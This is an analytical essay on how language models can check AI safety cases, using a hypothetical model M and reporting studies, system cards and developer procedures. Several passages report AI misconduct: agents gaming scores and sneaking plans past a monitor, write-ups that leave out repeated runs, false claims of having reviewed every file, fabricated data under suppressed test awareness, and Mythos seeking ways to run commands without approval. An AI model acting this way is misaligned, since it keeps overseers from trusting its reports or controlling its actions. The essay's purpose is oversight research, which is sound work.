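All four models sometimes referred to elements that did not exist in the case. They also misread existing elements. For example, the infusion pump case has two goals labelled G3, only one of which has support, but Gemini wrote that both lacked it. The reviews often included complaints about outside documents that the model had not been given. All four models also missed some undeveloped claims, although an unsupported claim is among the most basic faults in a safety case.

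The models rarely agreed on how to score individual cases, although their average scores all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative for nine of the 12 combinations of criterion and prompt. This measure treats a 2 and a 3 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, so it exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Still, a company could improve its score by using GPT-4.1 to score its case instead of DeepSeek-R1, the harshest of the four models.

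### Estimating how many defeaters remain

If two models search the same safety case for flaws, the overlap between their lists may indicate how many flaws both have missed. Bloomfield tried this with ChatGPT and Gemini Pro. Both models extracted claims from the report of Hardens, a project on verified safety software, and then looked for defeaters (reasons to doubt the claims).

The lists from ChatGPT and Gemini shared many of the main risks, such as incomplete requirements and faulty compilers. Some items were nearly identical, including missing links between documents. Others overlapped only partly. For example, ChatGPT's list included the risk that overly abstract models may conceal defects, while Gemini's included one particular model that might do so. Gemini's list also included doubts about the logic of the assurance case itself, and ChatGPT's included the risk that tools create false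 confidence.

Bloomfield then borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch n1 fish, tag them and put them back. Later they catch n2 fish and find tags on m of them. If the second catch is typical of the lake, the share with tags should be about the same as the share of all N fish that they tagged:

m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, so N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

For defeaters, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of defeaters on both. Suppose each model lists 24 defeaters and eight are on both lists. Together they found 24 + 24 − 8 = 40 different defeaters, and the estimated total is 24 × 24 / 8 = 72. These numbers are invented but close to Bloomfield's result, in which 40 defeaters led to an estimate of about 70. An estimate based on the 20 most important defeaters came to about 30.

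Bloomfield calls these estimates "not meaningful" and presents them only as a hint of a possible approach. One problem is that it can be unclear whether two defeaters are the same. If the invented example has eight more pairs, and each pair is a general worry and a specific instance of it, counting them as matches doubles m to 16. The estimate then falls from 72 to 36, which would suggest that the two models had found nearly everything. The method also assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful for models with similar training data.

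Defeaters also differ greatly in importance. Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered key, although they did find the general class it belongs to. For M, that would be like reporting that "the tests may not be representative" without suggesting that M can recognise the tests. An engineer who reads the general version may think of the specific one, or may mark the general one as dealt with and move on.

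Bloomfield found that the exchange with the models helped with understanding the case but was somewhat addictive and could displace actual thinking. It would be sensible for people to search for flaws before using a model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that the team look for defeaters in its own argument, then give the argument to experts in the organisation who did not help to build it. A model could search after the team and again after the experts, without replacing either.

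### Checklists and Defeater Cards

A checklist can make the search for flaws more systematic. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts the defeaters from six published safety arguments into seven categories. The examples here apply these categories to model M.

| Category | Possible objection to the case for M |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The company found no sabotage and concluded that there is none |
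| Context | Tired reviewers catch fewer flaws than reviewers did in the trial |
| Evidence validity | The test tasks leave out the kind of code that M will write most |
| Requirements | Nobody has stated what rate of planted flaws is acceptable |
| Structure | M's code gets no other check if the reviewers are away |
| Adversaries | An outsider hides instructions in a file that M reads |
| Uncertainty | M may cause harm in a way that nobody has thought of |

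Gohar and colleagues suggest giving the taxonomy to a language model as a guide, but have not tested whether this helps. They also warn that fixed categories may narrow the search for flaws. This is a real risk for AI systems because the taxonomy is based on machines such as drones, and its example of an adversary is someone who jams a drone's radio. A model that followed the taxonomy closely might never consider that M itself could be the adversary.

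In *Defeater Cards*, the same group (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater. They complain that some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". The form records what the objection is, why it matters, who or what found it, when and where it applies, how the developers will deal with it, what risk remains, and whether the defeater is still open.

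A card for test recognition might record that the objection affects the link between the 10,000 tasks and Claim A, that it applies whenever test tasks differ visibly from real ones, and that the company will compare M's behaviour on disguised tests. An engineer can act on this card far more easily than on a warning that the tests are unrepresentative.

The cards demand detail, which could lead a language model to make up data it doesn't have when filling them in. The group's example for a drone, for instance, gives the problem's frequency as 15% of 100 test missions. The prompt should therefore include an instruction to leave unknown fields blank.

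Gohar and colleagues also describe "defeater hacking", in which developers pick or omit defeaters to make a case look robust. Language models make this easy, because a company could ask a model for 200 objections, answer the 190 easiest and report that it had resolved 95% of the known defeaters. Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how people use the cards.

### Tests with planted flaws

To measure recall properly, researchers can plant known flaws in an argument and count how many the critic finds. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) did this in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, using 112 short texts whose arguments people had already drawn as graphs. They planted one structural error per graph and had Gemini 3.7 Flash check each graph three times.

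Gemini found every duplicate label, every link to a missing element, 97% of the loops and 93% of the missing fields in all three runs. However, the graphs had only three to ten elements, compared with hundreds in the cruise control and CERN cases.

Gemini also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical runs on 6% of the correct graphs. It made more false objections when a graph contained an exception, which is a premise that blocks an argument. It sometimes treated the exception as support. An exception works like an undercutting defeater, so treating it as support is the same mistake as counting "M may have recognised some of the tasks as tests" in M's favour.

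An ordinary program found all the planted errors in about a millisecond per graph, with no false objections. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend running such programs first and using language models only for questions that programs can't settle, such as whether the graph matches the text. Programs could also have helped in Yu and colleagues' study, since finding undeveloped claims and duplicate labels needs no judgement.

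Errors of substance are harder to find. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), language models checked research claims against recorded evidence. They caught about two thirds of the planted faults and raised no false alarms on 19 sound claims. Results for whole research papers are worse. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025), GPT-5 identified 39% of planted errors, even with ten guesses per paper, and the best system in *ProReviewer* (2026) found 27%.

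Models can do much better when they can run their own tests. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model found the planted flaw in a medical prediction model in 69 of 72 runs. The language model could send new queries to the system it was auditing, whereas a critic of a safety case usually has only the document.

There appears to be no published test of this kind for whole safety cases with flaws of substance. It would not be hard to design one. For model M, researchers could make copies of the case and plant one flaw in each:

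- a test report for the previous version of M
- a claim that reviewers catch "all" planted flaws, still citing the trial in which they caught 46 of 50
- a note in an appendix that a sibling of M checked the test tasks

Researchers would mix the altered safety cases with unaltered copies and record how often the critic objects to the changed passage and to its original version. They could not count every other objection as a false alarm, because a real safety case has flaws that nobody planted.

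The test would also need to be fairly large. If a critic found 18 of 20 planted flaws, its measured recall would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 97%. The result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

Human reviews of real cases could supply more natural flaws. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument assumes that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. The reviewers found counterexamples in ordinary accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight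 Capital more than $460 million.

The reviewers also checked a premise for which Google DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples", and found neither formal threat modelling nor worked examples in the paper. Raising these objections took outside knowledge and careful reading. The objections could form part of an answer key for a test in which researchers give a model the same safety case and count how many of them it raises. The test would need a model trained before the review came out in April 2026, or a review that is not yet public.

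## Producing and checking the experiments behind the argument

A critic who reads only the safety case for model M has to trust that its test tasks and review trial were sound. Models now do a good deal of the work of designing, running, grading and writing up such experiments. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, including to run experiments. A model drafting a safety case can therefore cite a test report accurately and still repeat a mistake that another model made earlier.

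### One result, from test design to evidence

Suppose the company leaves most of the work behind Claim A to models. Each step then involves a judgement.

| Step | What a model decides | Possible mistake in the test of M |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which situations might lead M to plant a flaw | Every task takes minutes, while M's real work takes days |
| Writing tasks | What a realistic task looks like | The tasks share a style that M recognises |
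| Running | Which failed runs to repeat | M gets another try whenever its code crashes |
| Grading | Whether odd code is sabotage or an honest bug | The grader excuses a planted flaw as a bug |
| Counting | Which runs to leave out | 400 "broken" runs drop out of the total |
| Writing up | How strongly to word the result | "The grader found no sabotage" becomes "there was no sabotage" |
| Checking | Whether the write-up matches the records | The checker reads the summary and skips the logs |
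| Use as evidence | Which claim the result supports | A result about short tasks supports a claim about all of M's work |

The safety argument then contains a single line, "10,000 test tasks with no sabotage", and a reader can't see any of these decisions in it.

They can matter a lot. Suppose M actually attempted 10,400 tasks, and three of the 400 excluded runs contained sabotage. The 95% upper bound on M's sabotage rate would then be about 7.75/10,400, or 0.07%, instead of 0.03%. (7.75 is the upper limit on the expected number of cases when a tester sees three.)

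Grading can change a result far more. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that automatic grading must capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the model under test. The evaluation group METR had this problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", roughly how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts to cheat. METR (2026) does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. A safety case that quoted only one of them would hide how much the result depends on that choice.

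### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In an Anthropic study from August 2026, models did nearly everything except choose the tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them train bad behaviour out of small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on one kind of failure for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

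1. The agent reads a survey of earlier methods and the results so far, then proposes a training method.
2. It describes the method in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

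The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives a geometric mean of 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%, so a method had to work on every benchmark to score well. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

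The table lists the best result for each of the ten failures, from an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% |
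| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive the content | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling doubt | 39% |
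| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy scores, typically more than 150. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was.

The held-out tests are better evidence. For all ten failures, models trained with the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour over several turns, and the trained models did better on almost every failure and conversation length. They had used the held-out scores to choose which methods to audit, so Petri is the less biased test of those methods.

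The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the researchers submitted one idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs after each result.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so this comparison lacks the independent test that the main experiments had.

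Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They don't know whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody tested. A rare or unknown failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. In the case about M, this work could support a claim that training had reduced a known kind of deception, but it provides little evidence about sabotage that no test has yet provoked.

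Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) because the agents had cheated. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it used training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result.

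The 2.4% is the rate of detected cheating. An automated monitor flagged suspicious runs, and Opus 4.8 confirmed them. If this process missed four in ten cases, the true number would be about 65 cases, or 4%. Opus 4.8 was also the researcher and the monitor that approved the code, so the figure partly depends on trusting the model to check its own work. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might evade it more often.

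People overstate results too. Chen and colleagues wrote in the earlier version's title that the agents can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, without the word "well-characterized", and in its abstract that they did so "while preserving general capability". They changed this to "largely preserving" in the later abstract. Anyone who cited the earlier version in a safety case would claim more than Chen and colleagues now do.

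### Write-ups that promise more than the results

Anthropic's agents had a score to improve. Two other studies gave agents more open-ended research, and the results were much worse.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as a recently published human method that they had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous count that ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

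Fable 5 and Sol both repeated near-identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods built on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but the omissions meant that people had to check every result.

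The same omission could easily distort the case for M. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of planted flaws on average. In a single trial with 50 flaws, they would have an 11% chance of catching 46 or more. If an agent ran five trials and reported only the best, the chance would rise to 45%, and the sentence "reviewers caught 46 of 50" would still be true.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The people who wrote those papers then graded the agents' results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

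The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent was supposed to design a detector for changes in a model's input data. After a few of its ideas failed, it concluded that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them, and reported negative results. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it each time.

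When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, but in Epoch's test it inflated its score. This may be because Epoch's task gave it a number to beat, though with so few runs it's hard to know. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a model that reported one experiment honestly will do the same in the next.

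Problems with agents' reports are also common in larger samples. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* covers a December 2026 assessment of 135 papers written by AI agents, 114 of which had integrity defects.

Agents also overstate how much checking they have done. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with records of which files they had opened. In 68% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. If a model reports that it has read all 10,000 of M's transcripts,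 the company should check the access log.

### Finding errors in research papers

Researchers have tested models as checkers mainly on scientific papers, which are more like the reports behind a safety case than student essays are. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, an early benchmark of real errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged or that had led to a retraction. It cautions that the tested papers may also contain unrecorded errors, so a correct objection can count as a false alarm.

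SPOT is now mostly of historical interest. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its own, found over half of the 29 faulty equations or proofs in a subset of 26 mathematics and computer science papers. This subset leaves out duplicated figures and similar visual errors, which make up much of SPOT.

Most newer tests plant errors in papers instead. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used a model to insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or the general argument. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting information. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026)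 tested error detection in economics papers that evaluate public policies.

| Test | System with the highest score | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, 177 errors | Skepthical, which combines several models with tools | 71% |
| Machine learning, 180 errors | GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 81% |
| Psychology, 100 errors | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Policy evaluation, one error per paper | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |

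Models have improved very quickly on Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test. The best ones found about 30% of errors roughly 18 months earlier, five in six by February 2026, and 99% in July. But they find a smaller share of the errors when a paper contains several, and their confidence is too unreliable for deciding when a person can skip the review. The test also covers only the kinds of error in its codebook. A newer model would probably beat the other scores in the table, but these limits are a reason not to expect 99% on a safety report with many different faults.

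Tools help most when they supply something the model lacks. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in a single reading with detailed instructions, and 91% as an agent that could run code. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to fetch the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in these papers, while no other system found more than 27%. A checker for M's test report should likewise have the raw results and a way to recalculate the totals.

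False alarms are harder to measure. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 10% for most systems on unaltered papers, with mathematics the main source. They counted only clear claims of error, so the rates exclude vague complaints. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments to catch 66 planted errors, about 11 for each error caught. Some of the other comments were probably right, but someone would still have to read them all.

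Models also did much of the scoring in these tests. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models to decide whether a review had found each error, and compared the panel's decisions with a person's on only one paper. The three models were unanimous on 93.5% of decisions, but unanimous decisions can still be wrong. Litvak also used a model as the judge and checked a few cases by hand.

### Do models catch the overstatements they make?

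These scores suggest that models are better at checking research than at doing it, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. A planted error is usually confined to one place, as with a wrong sign or a total that doesn't add up. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed mostly by choosing weak experiments and drawing conclusions that were too strong for the results.

Models can notice that kind of failure. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could send their drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. For the failed detector, the reviewing agent objected, much as the human reviewer did, that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the paper's negative conclusion. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

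However, it was too mild, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the human experts rejected outright, and it listed the most serious flaws among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, that tool found only 41% of the planted astrophysics errors.

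A long run of rejections also doesn't show that the reviewing agent could recognise good work, because Kirgis and colleagues had no good agent-written paper to give it. On another test, *SoundnessBench* (2026), models were far too generous. They were given research proposals that human reviewers had rated as unsound, and judged 67% of those from 2022 and 78% of those from 2026 to be sound. The paper's explanation is that models may give too little weight to weaknesses they have already identified. A company that asks a model about M's tests should therefore read the model's objections and decide for itself how serious they are.

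Some reviewing systems miss many overstated or mistaken claims. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one system found only 20% of the errors planted in a paper's claims and 26% of those in its experiments.

Omissions are even harder to find. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all eleven together found 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would have missed practically none. All seven errors they missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

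That is worrying, because the most misleading write-ups in these studies also depended on omissions. Sol left out its repeated runs, and Tosato's agents left out the files they had not read. If a report gives a result as "reviewers caught 46 of 50" and omits four other trials, a model that reads only the report has no particular evidence that anything is missing.

Models do better when they have access to the logs. The most common form of cheating in Anthropic's study was resubmitting an unchanged method, which is essentially what Sol and Fable 5 did in Epoch's test. Opus 4.8 confirmed 26 cases in Anthropic's study by reading the full records. So models can catch at least some of the overstatements they produce, provided they see what happened as well as what the author chose to report. It is less clear whether they will keep up as authors become more capable.

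Some of this checking doesn't need a language model. The company could fix the number of test tasks and the rules for excluding runs before M starts, much as Anthropic's agents had to describe each method before seeing its score. An ordinary program could then compare the number of runs in the log with the number reported in the safety case. If the log had 10,400 and the safety case had 10,000, somebody could look into the missing 400 before anyone relied on Claim A.

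## How AI developers use models on their own safety documents

AI companies already write documents much like the safety case for model M, and Anthropic has its own models check some of the text. It has published reviews in which a Claude model comments on the company's assessment of another Claude model. Under OpenAI's rules for safety documentation, people do the equivalent work. At both companies, models also help produce the evidence behind the documents.

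### What the two companies require

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release and, less often, a risk report on all its models and safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the risk report covers overall risk, while the system card covers how a new model changes it. The company's experts write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

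Some of the risk reports are effectively safety arguments. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, makes numbered claims. Claim 1 concerns what to expect given earlier models and how Anthropic trains its models. Claim 2 concerns the alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Claim 3 is that the model could not undermine that assessment. The case for M has no equivalent of Claim 3, although test recognition is the most serious objection to that case.

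In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues. 卜 describes the procedure:

1. The documentation covers the model's alignment training, the sandbox that contains it and the live monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
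3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

Auditors must get enough access to verify the argument. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI must start a plan to pause the affected runs.

People therefore do the criticising and judging. Whoever writes the dissent report must estimate the remaining risk as well as list defeaters. Neither company's procedure assigns the drafting to a model, though staff may well use one to help with the wording.

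The guidelines cover earlier stages of development than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to Californian and EU law and mainly covers models the company has already deployed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes current practice in research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training runs have no internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

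Developers use models to produce some of the evidence for their safety documents. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the sandbox used to contain models, and says in its guidelines that agents should find and repair faulty training environments. Developers might cite a model's failure to break out as evidence in a safety case that the sandbox is secure. This is good evidence if the model tried its best, but a model trying to escape would have a reason not to report a weakness it found.

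### Mythos Preview reviews the Opus 4.7 assessment

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and said it would not make the model generally available. Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a 232-page system card, which includes Mythos Preview's review of the card's alignment section. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, a commentary published the same day, reproduces the request for the review and the review's main comments.

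Anthropic gave Mythos a near-final draft of the section and access to the relevant discussions on its internal Slack. It told Mythos that the section should be "a broadly accurate summary of the state of our internal investigations" and asked it to compare the two and say whether the draft misrepresented anything material, left out important concerns or fell short in some other important way.

Mythos called the section a fair summary. It found that the draft disclosed the three issues that had received the most attention inside the company:

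- Opus 4.7 showed more awareness of being tested.
- When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that awareness, deception rose by more than in recent earlier models.
- The model did worse than before on some categories of misuse.

Mythos also criticised some summary points as "milder" than the detailed sections, or than the language researchers had used while working. It wrote that staff had assembled the assessment under time pressure and would have liked longer to resolve open questions, especially about test awareness. It added that there was less evidence from use inside the company than for some earlier releases, and advised readers to weigh the overall conclusions with these limitations in mind.

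Anthropic printed the review word for word and, according to AllThings.How, said that it broadly agreed. It released the model without resolving the open questions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, gives the assessment's verdict that the model is "largely well-aligned and trustworthy", with some faults in how it behaves. That verdict includes none of the reviewer's caveats.

The finding about test awareness matters most for the safety argument. Researchers identified internal patterns that appear when Opus 4.7 recognises a test, suppressed them and reran the tests. Deception and important omissions increased slightly more than they had in earlier models. In some transcripts the model fabricated data or claimed to be human. In one kind of case it failed to find real vulnerabilities in code and inserted fake ones. Anthropic considered the effect modest but "moderately concerning",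 because some of the model's honesty might depend on test-like conditions.

This is an undercutting defeater, like test recognition in the case for M. The card's executive summary calls the effect modest and omits the concern, the kind of softening that Mythos criticised.

### What the comparison could catch

For this review, Anthropic sensibly gave Mythos the internal discussions along with the draft, so it could detect if the draft omitted a concern that staff had raised. Models that read only a finished report often miss omissions, as they did in Litvak's test.

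The same design limits what the review can establish. Mythos was asked to check the summary, not to investigate Opus 4.7 again, and comparing the draft with Slack discussions would not reveal a problem that nobody there had thought of. All the limitations Mythos mentioned concerned matters that staff already knew about. That makes the review useful to outsiders, who can't read Anthropic's Slack, but it is weak evidence that the assessment itself was right.

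How reassuring the word "fair" is depends on how often Mythos would notice an omission. Suppose one draft in five omits an important concern, and the reviewer wrongly objects to one sound draft in ten. If it notices 80% of real omissions, then

P(omission, given a favourable review) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%.

In this invented example, the favourable review cuts the chance of an omission from 20% to 5%. If the reviewer noticed only 20% of omissions, the chance would fall only to 18%, and the review would be very weak evidence that nothing was missing. Anthropic could measure the real numbers by deleting a known concern from each of 50 old drafts, mixing them with intact ones and counting how often the reviewer objects.

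The choice of reviewer also raises a problem of circular trust. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "according to our evaluations". If those evaluations are too lenient, they have probably overstated the alignment of both the subject model and its reviewer. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos was moving code for a user while the classifier that approves its commands was down. Over about 70 exchanges, it tried roughly 25 ways to run commands without approval. This is a reason not to assume good behaviour from good average scores, though it doesn't show that Mythos would write a dishonest review.

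*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* credits Anthropic for publishing the criticism but expresses more concern about how quickly the methods became routine. Anthropic presented its analysis of models' internal signals as new in the Mythos card, then used the same method as a standard check nine days later. The commentary argues that the company is making signals that used to need independent judgement part of its release process, when it could pause and recalibrate instead.

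That worry applies to the model review too. Readers study such a passage carefully while it is unusual, but by the fifth system card they may treat "the model found the summary fair" as a formality.

### The reviews that followed

The review continued in at least the next two cards. The cards for Opus 4.8 (28 May) and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) both have a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment", which comes right after the key findings and takes up about two pages.

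Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, also has a new section called "Reliability of this assessment". It brings together the tests of whether the model recognises evaluations, deliberately underperforms, favours other Claude models or could evade safeguards. The Opus 4.8 card spread these topics over several sections. A human critic can now find the main reasons to doubt the assessment in one place.

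Mythos 5 was also the most capable model Anthropic had trained. Mythos Preview was stronger than Opus 4.7, the model it reviewed, but a Claude review of Mythos 5 had to come from a weaker model or from Mythos 5 itself. A weaker reviewer can still notice that a known concern is missing from the draft, since that mostly takes careful reading. It is less likely to notice that the subject model has gamed a test.

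One reason to expect more of this is the amount of text involved. The June card runs to more than 300 pages and came out 12 days after the previous one. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 launches, has left OpenAI and says that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. A model that reads a draft and the related discussions in minutes is very helpful under such pressure, but the same pressure leaves people little time to check its output.

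### Slips in published documents

Models seem well suited to the more modest job of checking for consistency. The Mythos Preview card included a plot labelled "Dishonesty rate" on which Mythos scored highest, at 80%, but the title and context suggested that the plot really showed honesty. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest* describes how a reader uploaded the card to Opus 4.6 and asked whether any plots had problems. This plot was the first one it flagged. We can't judge the rate of false alarms from a single success, and the post acknowledges that they can be a chore to sort through, although checking one flagged plot takes only a minute.

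Other errors affect the safety argument directly. Three days after publishing its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) corrected a passage to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The original wording could have led readers to cite the test as evidence for a broader claim than it supports. A model with access to the test records could plausibly have caught this before publication.

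Wording can also differ between documents. The executive summary of the June card puts alignment risk at "low". The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the same assessment of Fable 5 as "very low". Anthropic announced a change from very low to low in the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The June summary may just be loosely worded, but a reader who compared it with the later card would conclude that the risk level had not changed.

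Anthropic attributes the new rating to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Comparing the June draft with the discussions behind it could not have supplied these facts, because they emerged later.

### Opus 4.6 and the software that tested it

A model can also affect a safety document before anyone starts writing it. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model to help debug the software that evaluated it. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

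Suppose M's test checker keeps crashing on long files, and M fixes the crash by making the checker skip them. Any flaw planted in a long file then counts as a clean result, and the safety case would still report 10,000 tasks with no sabotage. This could happen without M intending it, and an engineer in a hurry might accept the fix because the crashes have stopped.

A correction to the Opus 4.6 card illustrates how such software affects a score, though this score measures ability, not safety. An improved checking system flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by an unintended route on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. That difference is trivial for web research, but in the case for M, even three overlooked acts of sabotage would more than double the upper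 bound on the rate.

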